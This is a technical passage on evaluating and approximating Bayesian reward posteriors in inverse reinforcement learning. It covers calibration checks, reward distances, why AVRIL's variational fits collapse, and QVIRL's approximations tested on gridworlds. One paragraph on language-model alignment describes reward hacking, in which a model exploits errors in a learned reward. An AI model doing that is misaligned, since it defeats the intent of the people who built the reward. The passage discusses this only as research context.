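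When rewards are drawn from the prior and experts follow the assumed model, the average shortfall over many problems equals the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, because the true reward is a draw from the exact posterior given the demonstrations. Computing $q$'s part of this divergence estimate therefore requires no reference samples. Scoring the reference posterior is harder because its samples don't directly give a density. In the QVIRL experiments, Bajgar and colleagues estimated that density with kernel density estimation, whose smoothing can lower the reference's score enough for a good approximation to match it.

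Coverage has two meanings that are easy to confuse:

- Calibration coverage, the earlier check on ValueWalk, is how often, over many problems drawn from the prior, a 90% interval from $q$ contains the true reward.
- Exact mass is the share of the reference posterior that the interval holds for one particular set of demonstrations. It is the percentage in the table above, and the user computes it by counting reference samples inside the interval.

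Calibration coverage is the average of exact mass over data sets. A 90% interval therefore has perfect calibration coverage if it holds 99% of the exact posterior for half the data sets and 81% for the other half. These errors are visible in the exact mass for each data set, but exact mass can still be close to 90% when the approximation is both shifted and too wide. For example, if the exact posterior is $N(0,1)$, a normal approximation with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.3 has a 90% interval that holds 91% of it.

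### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turned calibration coverage into a test of every interval at once. Applied to rewards, it works as follows:

1. Draw a reward function from the prior.
2. Simulate an expert's demonstrations under it.
3. Run the inference method and draw $L$ samples from its posterior.
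4. Pick a quantity, such as the reward of one square, and count how many samples fall below its true value.

If the posterior is exact, the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $L$, so the histogram of counts over many repetitions should be flat. A posterior that is too narrow makes the histogram U-shaped, because the true value too often lies above or below most of the samples. With the standard deviation halved, 41% of true values would fall in the outermost tenth of the ranks. A posterior that is too wide produces a hump in the middle, and a biased one tilts the histogram, with samples that are too low giving counts that are too high. Correlated MCMC samples also create spikes at the ends, so they need thinning first.

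The test requires many runs. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations for each bar of the histogram, so 100 gridworlds are enough for only five bars per quantity. The test must still average over the prior because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains, even exact Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single true value.

A method that ignores the demonstrations and reports the prior unchanged passes this test. The true reward and the method's samples are all drawn from the prior, so every rank is equally likely. Measuring how much of the exact posterior's mass lies inside the method's interval reveals the failure. Suppose the prior is $N(0,1)$ and the demonstrations reduce the exact posterior's standard deviation to 0.5. The prior's 90% interval then holds 99.9% of the exact posterior when that posterior is centred on 0, but only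 24% when it is centred on 2, even though the average over all data sets is 90%.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that simulation-based calibration can detect a posterior that equals the prior if the ranked quantity depends on the data as well as the parameters. Researchers had widely believed this was impossible. Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the likelihood, which in the reward setting is the probability of the demonstrations under the true reward and under each sample. If the samples come from the prior, most of them explain the demonstrations worse than the true reward does, so the true reward usually ranks near the top. In a test with two unknown means, a posterior equal to the prior failed the check after a handful of simulations.

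Smaller omissions are harder to detect. Modrák and colleagues needed about 20 simulations to detect that one of three data points had been left out, but when they left out one of 20, the discrepancy in the joint likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations. A bug that drops one step from 25 steps of demonstrations could go undetected in the same way.

A method can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for the demonstrations the user has. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by checking calibration conditional on the observed data. The paper demonstrates the check on a multilevel model, a model governed by differential equations and a neuroscience model.

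### Single rewards and combinations of rewards

Most of these measures are easiest to compute for one reward at a time, which leaves out correlations. Modrák and colleagues tested a posterior that had the correct distribution for each of two parameters but no correlation between them, although the exact posterior had a correlation of 0.8. It passed calibration on both parameters but failed on their sum, difference and product, and failed soonest on the likelihood.

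Huggins and colleagues used variational inference to fit a regression with two correlated coefficients, using a family of distributions that treats the coefficients as independent. One version of the fit had an error of only 0.09 in the standard deviations, but its covariance error was 0.72, against an overall scale of 0.93. Its $\hat k$ was 0.34, low enough to suggest a good fit. Allowing the family to represent correlation reduced the covariance error to below 0.1.

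A practical way to account for correlations between rewards is to compare the two posteriors on the difference in return between two fixed policies. Each reward sample gives one such difference, so the user can compute a one-dimensional Wasserstein distance or an interval. The difference is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights set by how often each policy visits each square, so errors in the correlations can affect it. Checking a few pairs of policies leaves other weighted sums untested.

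### Reward differences that change no behaviour

A distance between raw rewards includes the full change made by potential shaping. In the earlier endless task, subtracting 2 from every reward changed no choice, but it moves each reward by 2 units. If $p$ and $q$ differ only in how they spread probability across rewards related by potential shaping, their Wasserstein distance can be large even though they give the same predictions for everything the agent might do. A small distance can also mislead. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, observe that a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

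Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that removes shaping and scale. It first replaces each reward function $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. Any shaping term cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1. If the reward depends only on the current square, the formula reduces to $\gamma$ times the difference between the next square's reward and the average reward. In such a gridworld EPIC therefore removes only a constant and the scale. As in the earlier task with an exit, the constant matters if the agent can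 end the episode, so an absorbing end state must keep its reward of zero in this calculation.

EPIC ignores the transition probabilities, so the same distance applies in any environment with the same states, actions and discount rate. STARC metrics use the probabilities and also remove changes that shift reward between an action's possible successors. They transform each reward, divide by its size and measure the distance between the results. One transformation that Skalse and colleagues propose is

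$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s),$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under any fixed policy $\pi$. This is the advantage of action $a$, meaning how much better it is than following $\pi$. In the endless task with a policy that picks at random, the advantages are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B both before and after the subtraction, so the STARC distance is zero.

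Both metrics compare two reward functions. They can be extended to posteriors by transforming every sample from $p$ and $q$ and then computing a Wasserstein distance, but the step that removes scale should probably be left out. Suppose a posterior gives equal probability to a reward that favours A by 10 and one that favours B by 1. On average, A is better by 4.5, but if both rewards are rescaled to the same size, A and B tie. Scale also affects how consistently the expert is predicted to choose the option with the higher reward.

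### Predicted policies and decision regret

Comparing behaviour avoids the problem of equivalent rewards. The predicted policy is the posterior average of the Boltzmann action probabilities, which the user can estimate by finding the Q-values for each sampled reward. In each state, the total variation distance between two predicted policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. It is 0 if the policies agree and 1 if they never choose the same action. Averaging this distance over states gives a single number.

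This number does not reflect what the posterior is uncertain about. One posterior may put all its probability on an expert who picks left or right at random, while another gives equal probability to an expert who always goes left and one who always goes right. Their predicted policies are identical, but the user would learn much more from a further demonstration in the second case. The distance also does not reflect the stakes. With $\beta=2$, changing the gap between two Q-values from 0.5 to −0.5 changes the probability of the first action from 73% to 27%, a total variation of 0.46, whether 0.5 is a trivial loss or a serious one.

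Decision regret measures the loss directly. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and let $\pi_q$ be the policy that looks best under $q$. The regret is

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{r\sim p}\big[J_r(\pi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{r\sim p}\big[J_r(\pi_q)\big].$$

The expectations are averages over the reference samples. Because return is linear in the reward, a policy's average return over these samples equals its return under the average reward, so it only needs to be evaluated once. A user who cares about bad cases can replace the expectation with CVaR, but then this shortcut no longer works. Return under the true reward measures something different, because even the exact posterior can lead to a poor policy in a single problem.

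Decision regret can be zero even for a very inaccurate posterior if one option is clearly best, and it applies only to the environment and criterion tested. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, so its regret is zero. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

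## Why variational reward posteriors come out too narrow

Variational inference usually minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$. If the family of distributions chosen for $q$ can't match the shape of the exact posterior $p$, minimising the divergence in this direction tends to produce too narrow a fit. AVRIL, a variational method, also ties the reward distribution to a single Q-function, so a tuning parameter largely determines the posterior's width.

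### Avoiding improbable rewards

$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ averages $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$, so any probability that $q$ puts where $p$ is tiny contributes large log ratios. If $q$ leaves out a region where $p$ is substantial, the divergence increases only because $q$ must then be higher than $p$ somewhere else.

In the earlier example with equal peaks at −5 and 5, a normal distribution over one peak has a KL divergence from $p$ of 0.69. A normal distribution with the exact posterior's mean of 0 and variance of 26 has a divergence of 3.7, because much of its probability falls where $p$ has very little. At the midpoint between the peaks, its density is about 50,000 times too high. An optimiser will therefore settle on one peak or the other, depending on where it starts. A reward posterior fitted this way might keep the explanation that the goal is attractive and drop the one that everywhere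 else is unpleasant.

Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ over normal distributions would give the wide fit instead. But that requires averages over the exact posterior, which variational inference is meant to avoid computing.

A posterior with one peak can also produce a narrow fit if it has a sharp edge. In the earlier example, an expert with $\beta=3$ made ten detours around a hazard. Suppose the two routes are equally good when the hazard's reward is 0, and that reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The exact posterior is then close to the negative half of the prior, with mean −8.6 and standard deviation 5.9. The best normal fit has mean −9.1 and standard deviation 3.3, and its 90% interval holds only 61% of the exact posterior. Because the fit is symmetric, widening it would put more probability on positive rewards, where $p$ is almost zero.

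### Two correlated rewards

Many variational methods also treat the rewards as independent, which statisticians call a mean-field approximation. Suppose the exact posterior for two rewards is normal, each reward has variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. Let $q$ be a pair of independent normal distributions with the correct means and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\frac12\left[\frac{v_1+v_2}{1-\rho^2}-2+\ln(1-\rho^2)-\ln v_1-\ln v_2\right].$$

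Setting the derivative with respect to $v_1$ to zero gives $1/(1-\rho^2)=1/v_1$, and the same holds for $v_2$. The fitted variance of each reward is therefore $1-\rho^2$, while the exact variance is 1. At these fitted variances, the divergence is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$.

| Correlation | Fitted variance | KL(q‖p) in nats | Exact mass in the fitted 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 85% |
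| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 1.16 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 1.96 | 18% |

At a correlation of 0.95, the fitted standard deviation is 0.31. The fitted 90% interval for either reward extends 0.51 on each side of the mean, while the exact interval extends 1.64.

The fitted variance $1-\rho^2$ is the variance one reward would have if the other were known. Turner, Berkes and Sahani derive this result for two successive values of a time series in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, and note that the fit leaves out all uncertainty about the previous value. The exact posterior is a long, thin ellipse along the diagonal, and the independent fit is a circle. A circle with the correct variance for each reward would lie mostly outside the ellipse and have a divergence of 8.1 nats, so the optimiser shrinks the circle until it fits the ellipse's short side.

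Turner and colleagues also show that for normal posteriors the minimised divergence is the log of the exact posterior's volume divided by the fit's volume. Since a divergence can't be negative, the fit's volume is never larger than the exact posterior's. For two variables with a correlation of 0.95, the fit's area is 31% of the exact posterior's.

The independent fit is overconfident about the sum of the two rewards but underconfident about their difference. It gives both a variance of 0.195, whereas the exact variance is 3.9 for the sum, which is 20 times as large, and 0.1 for the difference, which is about half as large. The fit's effect on a decision therefore depends on which combination of rewards matters to that decision.

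The shrinkage can get worse with more rewards, because each reward's fitted variance is the variance it would have if all the other rewards were known. With nine rewards and a correlation of 0.95 between every pair, the fitted variance falls to 0.056.

Variational methods have the same difficulty with time-series models when successive values are strongly correlated. In the technical report *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, Turner and Sahani (2011) find that the fitted variance for slowly changing series is between 20% and 0.2% of the true variance. They also consider two on–off variables that almost always agree. If the variables agree 99% of the time and each is equally likely to be on or off, the best independent fit assigns about 99% probability to one of the two settings for each variable. Assuming independence can therefore concentrate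 the fit on one explanation as well as shrink its spread.

### How demonstrations create correlations

Demonstrations produce strong correlations because a choice is evidence about the differences between Q-values, not about their overall level.

Suppose an expert with $\beta=1$ can choose between two exits whose rewards have independent normal priors with standard deviation 10. The expert takes each exit once. The rewards must then be fairly similar, so the standard deviation of their difference falls from 14.1 to 1.8. The standard deviation of their sum stays at 14.1 because the choices give no information about it. The two rewards therefore have a correlation of about 0.97. Each has a standard deviation of about 7.1, but the best fit that treats them as independent gives each a standard deviation of about 2.

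Two observations were enough to produce this correlation, so a strong correlation doesn't require much data. More demonstrations of both choices would further narrow the posterior over the reward difference and increase the correlation. If the expert always took the same exit, the posterior would have an edge instead, and the best normal fit could shrink as it did in the hazard example.

Longer routes spread these correlations over more squares, since a Q-value is a discounted sum of rewards along a path. In the QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues point out that the Bellman equation couples Q-values along trajectories, so they model the correlations between Q-values explicitly. The strong correlations they found in the nine-state grid are an example of this coupling.

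### AVRIL's objective

AVRIL gives each reward a normal distribution $q_\phi$ whose mean and variance come from a neural network, or from a table in small problems. The standard variational objective averages the likelihood of the demonstrations over rewards drawn from $q_\phi$. Optimising it requires computing optimal Q-values for every draw and differentiating through the planning that produced them.

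Chan and van der Schaar avoid this by learning one Q-function, $Q_\theta$, alongside the reward distribution. They call the step "theoretically suspect", since a Q-function belongs to a single reward and can't reflect a whole distribution of them. The resulting objective, which AVRIL maximises, is a sum over demonstrated steps $(s,a,s',a')$:

$$\sum_{\mathcal D}\left[\log\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}}-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\big)+\lambda\log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)\right].$$

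The likelihood term trains $Q_\theta$ to predict the expert's actions. On its own, it would amount to behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward. The term doesn't contain $q_\phi$, so the demonstrations have no direct effect on the reward distribution.

The prior term keeps each reward's distribution close to its prior. With a standard normal prior, it also pulls the rewards implied by $Q_\theta$ towards zero. Chan and van der Schaar prove this for the case where the mean reward equals the implied reward.

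The constraint term links the reward distribution $q_\phi$ to the Q-function. The Q-function implies a reward of $Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma Q_\theta(s',a')$ for each step, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective favours reward distributions that give this value a high density. The term comes from requiring the average of $-\log q_\phi$ at the implied rewards to stay below a limit $\varepsilon$. If the mean of $q_\phi$ already equals the implied reward, this requirement caps the variance at $e^{2\varepsilon}/2\pi$. With $\varepsilon=0$, the cap is 0.16, compared with a prior variance of 1.

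This objective is no longer $\log p(\mathcal D)$ minus a KL divergence to the posterior, so maximising it does not minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$. AVRIL can't represent correlations between rewards, but the prior and constraint terms determine its fitted variance, not the formula $1-\rho^2$.

### What sets AVRIL's spread

The variance that maximises the objective can be found with a short calculation, which does not come from the AVRIL paper or from the ValueWalk and QVIRL papers that tested it. Take one reward with its own mean and variance $v$, and let its prior variance be $s$. Let $L$ be the total weight of the constraint terms for each prior term, and let $d^2$ be the average squared difference between the mean reward and the rewards that the Q-function implies. The parts of the objective that contain $v$ are

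$$\frac12\ln v-\frac{v}{2s}-\frac L2\ln v-\frac{L\,d^2}{2v}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by 2 gives

$$\frac{1-L}{v}-\frac1s+\frac{L\,d^2}{v^2}=0.$$

If the mean reward agrees exactly with the Q-function, $d=0$ and the solution is $v=(1-L)s$, a fixed fraction of the prior variance. The prior term penalizes narrowing through $\tfrac12\ln v$, and the constraint term favors it through $\tfrac L2\ln v$. Once $L$ reaches 1, the prior term no longer outweighs the constraint term, and the variance shrinks to zero.

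Demonstrations can affect the spread only through $d$, and a larger $d$ makes the distribution wider. With $L=0.5$ and a prior variance of 1, a reward that matches the Q-function ($d=0$) has variance 0.5, while one with $d=1$ has variance 1. In the original objective, every demonstrated step adds one prior term and one constraint term, so $L$ equals $\lambda$ regardless of the number of demonstrations. The exact posterior generally narrows as evidence accumulates, but this formula has no mechanism for that.

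The variance also affects the residual. As $v$ falls, the penalty $L\,d^2/2v$ grows, which pushes the mean reward and the Q-function closer together. The smaller residual then allows $v$ to fall further. When $L$ is 1 or more, this feedback can drive the variance almost to zero.

The formula applies to a table with separate parameters for each reward. A neural network shares parameters between states, so its fitted variances can differ from the formula's.

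Chan and van der Schaar's evidence on spread is a heat map of the standard deviation of each reward in a gridworld. They observed that high values roughly matched the states the expert hadn't visited. A good posterior should show this pattern, but they didn't compare theirs with an exact one. The objective could also produce the pattern without measuring uncertainty correctly. If the rewards are stored in a table, an unvisited state appears in none of the objective's terms, so training changes the variances of visited states and leaves the others at their starting values.

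### The two three-by-three tests

Bajgar and colleagues also compared AVRIL with ValueWalk's samples on the QVIRL paper's three-by-three grid, using five expert trajectories and a prior with a standard deviation of 66. At $\lambda=0.2$, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the samples had standard deviations between 40 and 64. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduced AVRIL's standard deviation to less than 0.001 in eight states, while lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

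Comparing these results with the formula requires knowing the number of constraint terms per prior term. Both tests included a version of AVRIL that uses the known transition probabilities and adds terms for states the expert never visited. According to the ValueWalk paper, this version has one prior term per state and one constraint term per state-action pair. The QVIRL gridworlds have five actions, so this would give $L=5\lambda$ and put the collapse at $\lambda=0.2$. However, the QVIRL appendix describes both terms as covering all states and actions, which, read literally, would give $L=\lambda$ and put the collapse at $\lambda=1$. The appendix also prints the constraint without its logarithm, presumably by mistake.

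The table gives the standard deviation that each count predicts when $d=0$.

| λ | One constraint term per prior term | Five constraint terms per prior term | Reported by Bajgar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 47 | Close to the prior's 66 |
| 0.2 | 59 | 0 | Below 0.2 in five of nine states |
| 0.5 | 47 | 0 | Below 0.001 in eight of nine states |

Only the code could confirm the count, but the results fit five to one better than equal counts, for which the formula predicts no collapse at any of these settings. The five-to-one prediction is somewhat low at $\lambda=0.1$, but residuals would raise it, and they could also explain why only some states collapsed at $\lambda=0.2$. At exactly $L=1$ the formula reduces to $v=d\sqrt{s}$, so a residual of 1 is enough to produce a standard deviation of 8.

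Ignoring correlations can't explain a collapse this large. In the two-reward example, shrinking a standard deviation from 40 to 0.2 would require a correlation of about 0.99999. The constraint term is a much more likely cause.

No value of $\lambda$ makes the formula behave like Bayesian updating. A low $\lambda$ gives a posterior close to the prior, which is too wide wherever the demonstrations are informative, and a high $\lambda$ gives nearly a point estimate. An intermediate $\lambda$ might match the average width of the exact posterior without matching the width for individual rewards. Bajgar and colleagues note that the AVRIL paper doesn't explain how to choose $\lambda$. In their test on 100 larger gridworlds, AVRIL was still overconfident after they tuned $\lambda$ against ValueWalk's samples.

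The centre of AVRIL's posterior was also wrong. Its mean rewards and state values stayed near zero in almost every state, although its Q-function still predicted actions consistent with the data. The hazard example suggests why. With a prior standard deviation of 66, the most probable hazard reward is about −3.5, because a small negative value is enough to explain ten detours and the prior favours values near zero. The exact posterior has a long lower tail, so its mean is about −53 and its standard deviation about 40. A method that collapses to a point will therefore tend to produce rewards that are too close to zero, as well as understate the uncertainty.

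In the ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL on the earlier nine-state grid, where it converged in 43 seconds. They had to enlarge the reward axis about fourfold to plot its distributions, under which the true rewards of the goal and the hazard were both extremely unlikely. They do not report $\lambda$, so the formula can't be checked against their results.

AVRIL's estimate for the hazard in that test was no lower than its estimates for most other squares. This error comes from missing information about the environment rather than from variational inference. The expert never entered the hazard, and the original AVRIL doesn't use transition probabilities, so it could not infer that the expert had avoided a shorter route. Bajgar and colleagues point out that ValueWalk would fail in the same way without a model of the environment. Giving AVRIL the transition probabilities corrected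 the error.

The version with transition probabilities did not correct the narrowness. Its posterior was also much narrower than ValueWalk's samples in the 2024 test, and the collapse in the 2026 test occurred with this version.

### AVRIL on imitation tasks

Chan and van der Schaar designed AVRIL to learn a usable policy and reward from recorded data alone, and much of the case for it is that it does this well and quickly. They tested it on intensive-care records, where the task was to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and, in a harder version, whether they would also give antibiotics. In both versions, AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods compared. A new policy trained on the learned reward performed almost as well as AVRIL's own policy. This is evidence that the posterior's mean reward is useful, but it doesn't test whether the posterior's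 spread is accurate.

AVRIL matched the expert on three simulated control tasks when it had enough demonstrations, though some specialised imitation methods needed fewer. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). In the ValueWalk paper, AVRIL trained on these tasks in one to five minutes, while ValueWalk took hours. But AVRIL did worse than behavioural cloning on the Atari game Pong in the QVIRL paper, with an average score of −5.2 (standard error 9.7) compared with 19.1.

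The control tasks have no reference posterior, so Bajgar and colleagues instead compared the policies learned with AVRIL and ValueWalk. They gave each method 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 expert trajectories and ran the resulting policies for 300 episodes. Both methods came close to expert performance with 15 trajectories, but ValueWalk reached that level with fewer.

They also measured how well each method predicted the expert's actions in 100 unseen trajectories. As ValueWalk received more demonstrations, its log likelihood rose and the entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly they spread probability over the actions, fell. One would expect a Bayesian method's predictions to become better and more confident in this way as evidence accumulates. AVRIL's log likelihood rose consistently only on LunarLander, where it started at about −10 per action, which corresponds to a probability of about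 0.00005 for the expert's action. Guessing evenly among the four actions would have given 0.25. The entropy of AVRIL's predictions tended to increase with more demonstrations.

Bajgar and colleagues interpret this as overfitting when data are scarce. A single Q-function can fit a few demonstrations with large gaps between Q-values and then make extremely confident predictions in unfamiliar states. Averaging over many plausible Q-functions makes those predictions less confident.

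ValueWalk also used much smaller neural networks, which can reduce overfitting. But when Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL networks of the same size, AVRIL performed about the same or worse, so network size is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison is still only indirect evidence about the reward posterior, because AVRIL's action predictions come from $Q_\theta$, whereas the variances in $q_\phi$ describe the rewards. The results show overconfidence in the Q-function, which is consistent with a narrow reward posterior, but they don't measure the posterior's width.

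### The objective in language models

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies AVRIL's objective to text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and good example texts serve as demonstrations. The method adds two outputs to a language model. One gives a Q-value for every possible next token, and the other gives the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over the reward for the text up to that point. A second version learns from pairs of texts in which people preferred one to the other.

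The version that learns from demonstrations has one prior term and one constraint term for each token, so $L=\lambda$. If each reward had its own parameters and $d=0$, the variance would be $(1-\lambda)s$ and would reach zero at $\lambda=1$. But all the rewards share the model's parameters, so this formula is only a rough guide.

Cai and colleagues report that their method outperforms standard approaches at modelling rewards, at fine-tuning a language model with the learned reward, and at training the model directly on the data. They interpret the results as a sign that it reduces reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in a learned reward. However, a method can perform this well with a good average reward even if its standard deviations are wrong. Checking the standard deviations against an exact posterior would require a much smaller problem, such as a text task with few tokens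 and short sequences, where ValueWalk or a sum over reward values could provide the reference.

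## Variational inference over Q-values and the test on 100 gridworlds

AVRIL ties every reward to a single estimate of the Q-function. QVIRL instead learns a distribution over the optimal Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it through the inverse Bellman equation, which ValueWalk also uses. To make this fast, Bajgar and colleagues assume a Gaussian family, approximate both the maximum over actions and the expert's action probabilities, and train with a loss similar but not identical to the standard variational objective. They measured the combined error of these choices against ValueWalk's samples on 100 random gridworlds.

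### A joint distribution over Q-values

For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the optimal Q-value, plus an embedding, a short list of numbers (four in the experiments). State-action pairs with closer embeddings have more strongly correlated Q-values. Together, these outputs define a joint normal distribution over the Q-values of any set of state-action pairs.

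These correlations largely determine the width of the reward distribution. If action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a single next state $s'$, whose value is $V^*(s')=\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$, the variance of the reward is

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Q^*(s,a),V^*(s')\big) + \gamma^2\sigma_V^2.$$

Suppose both values have standard deviation 30 and $\gamma=0.9$. With a correlation of 0.98, the reward's standard deviation is 6.4. With a correlation of 0.95 it is 9.5, and with no correlation it is 40. A small error in the correlation can therefore change the reward's spread by about half.

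A radial-basis-function kernel turns the embeddings into correlations. These are never negative, which rules out some plausible posteriors. For example, if either a goal in the east or a goal in the west could explain an expert's route, the Q-values near one goal should be high when those near the other are low.

This restriction probably didn't affect the gridworld test. For small problems where the reward depends only on the state, the paper's appendix describes a version that replaces the network with a table of state values and a full covariance matrix. On an eight-by-eight grid, this version has 64 means and 2,080 variances and covariances, and the covariances can be negative. If the test used this version, the results don't apply to the network and kernel that QVIRL uses on larger tasks.

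### The maximum over actions

The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so the reward has no simple distribution even when the Q-values do. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two jointly normal Q-values with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$, variances $\sigma_1^2,\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $c$, the mean of the larger one is exactly

$$\mu_1\Phi(\nu)+\mu_2\Phi(-\nu)+\omega\,\varphi(\nu),\qquad \omega^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2c,\quad \nu=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\omega},$$

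where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method treats this maximum as if it were normal, compares it with the third action's Q-value, and continues until it has included every action.

Clark's method has a small error in a case that can be checked by hand. For five independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has mean 1.163 and standard deviation 0.669. Clark's method gives 1.164 and 0.648.

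Bajgar and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, max-mean, which uses the Q-value distribution of the action with the highest mean as the distribution of the state's value. In the same example, max-mean gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It ignores the chance that one of the other four actions is better, so it underestimates the next state's value and therefore overestimates the implied reward.

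Bajgar and colleagues show this error in a three-by-three grid in their appendix. Using ValueWalk's posterior samples, they compared the rewards implied by the exact maximum with those implied by max-mean. The two agreed in seven squares, where one action in the next state was clearly best. In two squares towards the bottom left, the best next action was uncertain and max-mean overstated the reward. They use Clark's method for their main results and recommend max-mean only as a starting point for people writing their own version.

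With Clark's approximation, each reward is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is also normal. In larger environments with unknown transitions, QVIRL also replaces the average over next states with the single next state recorded in the data, which is exact only if the environment is deterministic.

### The skew that a normal distribution misses

On the three-by-three grid with the 10% chance of slipping, QVIRL's state-value distributions matched ValueWalk's samples well. Its reward distributions matched less well because many of the sampled reward distributions had a long lower tail, but QVIRL still roughly reproduced their means and variances.

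Some uses need more than a correct mean and variance. In the earlier example with an expert who takes ten detours around a hazard, the exact posterior has mean −8.6 and standard deviation 5.9. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts about 7% of its probability on positive rewards, where the exact posterior has almost none. The normal distribution's average over the worst 10% of cases is −19, compared with −21 for the exact posterior. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that warping the normal distribution could capture skew, but they don't test this.

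### The approximate likelihood

The probability that QVIRL assigns to an expert's action is the Boltzmann probability averaged over the uncertain Q-values. This average has no closed form, so QVIRL uses an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2021):

$$p(a|s)\approx\left[\sum_{a'}\exp\left(-\frac{\beta(\mu_a-\mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1+3\pi^{-2}\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_a-Q_{a'})}}\right)\right]^{-1}.$$

Uncertainty about the difference between two Q-values increases the denominator and moves the predicted choice closer to even.

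For two actions, Bajgar and colleagues compared the formula with averages over 10,000 random draws. They judged it reasonably good, though less accurate as the Q-values became less correlated. With two actions, the error is never much above two percentage points.

The error can be much larger in the gridworlds, which have five actions. Suppose four actions have a known Q-value of 0, and the fifth has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. With $\beta=2$, the correct average probability of the fifth action is about 41%, because it is clearly the best action almost half the time. The formula gives 20%, because it depends on the variances only when the means differ. A test with two actions can't reveal this problem, because two actions with equal means each have an average probability of 50% whatever their variances.

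Drawing random Q-values during training would avoid the formula. Bajgar and colleagues tried this, but training became unstable and the results were uncompetitive on every benchmark. They note that they did little tuning because the method was so slow.

### The loss

In small problems, QVIRL minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\log p(a|s)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\|\,p(r)\big),$$

where $q(r)$ is the derived reward distribution and $p(r)$ is the prior. The standard variational objective averages the log probability of each action over $q$. QVIRL averages the probability first and then takes the logarithm. Bajgar and colleagues call their loss "ELBO-like" (the ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the standard objective).

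The change makes the fit less confident. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable under the prior, and the expert's action has probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Bayes' rule and the standard objective both give the first a posterior probability of 0.9, but QVIRL's loss is lowest at about 0.76. After five such actions, the exact posterior probability is 0.99998, while QVIRL's loss gives 0.989. This error would remain even if the Gaussian family and both approximation formulas were perfect.

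The loss also can't use the expert's choices to separate two explanations that predict the same average behaviour. Suppose an expert goes left five times and right five times from the same square. One explanation is that both directions are equally good. Another gives equal probability to a strong preference for left and a strong preference for right. Bayes' rule almost eliminates the second, because an expert with a strong preference wouldn't split the choices evenly. In QVIRL's loss, both explanations predict 50% for every choice, so only the prior term separates them.

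Variational posteriors tend to be too narrow, and this loss widens them, so the two errors can offset each other and produce good coverage even when neither is small.

### The test on 100 gridworlds

Each grid has 64 squares with rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. Bajgar and colleagues made each square terminal with probability 0.1, and also made the 10% of squares with the highest rewards terminal. The agent can stay or move in four directions, but a random action replaces the chosen one 10% of the time. The discount rate is 0.9. A Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta=2$ gave five demonstrations, each starting from a random square and lasting at most five steps.

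All the methods used the transition probabilities, including AVRIL, which ran in a form modified to do so. QVIRL also used the expert's true $\beta$, and its prior was the distribution that had generated the rewards. ValueWalk supplied 5,000 samples per grid as the reference. AVRIL's constraint weight $\lambda$ was chosen to minimise the Wasserstein-1 distance to ValueWalk on ten separate grids, which gave AVRIL an advantage that QVIRL did not have.

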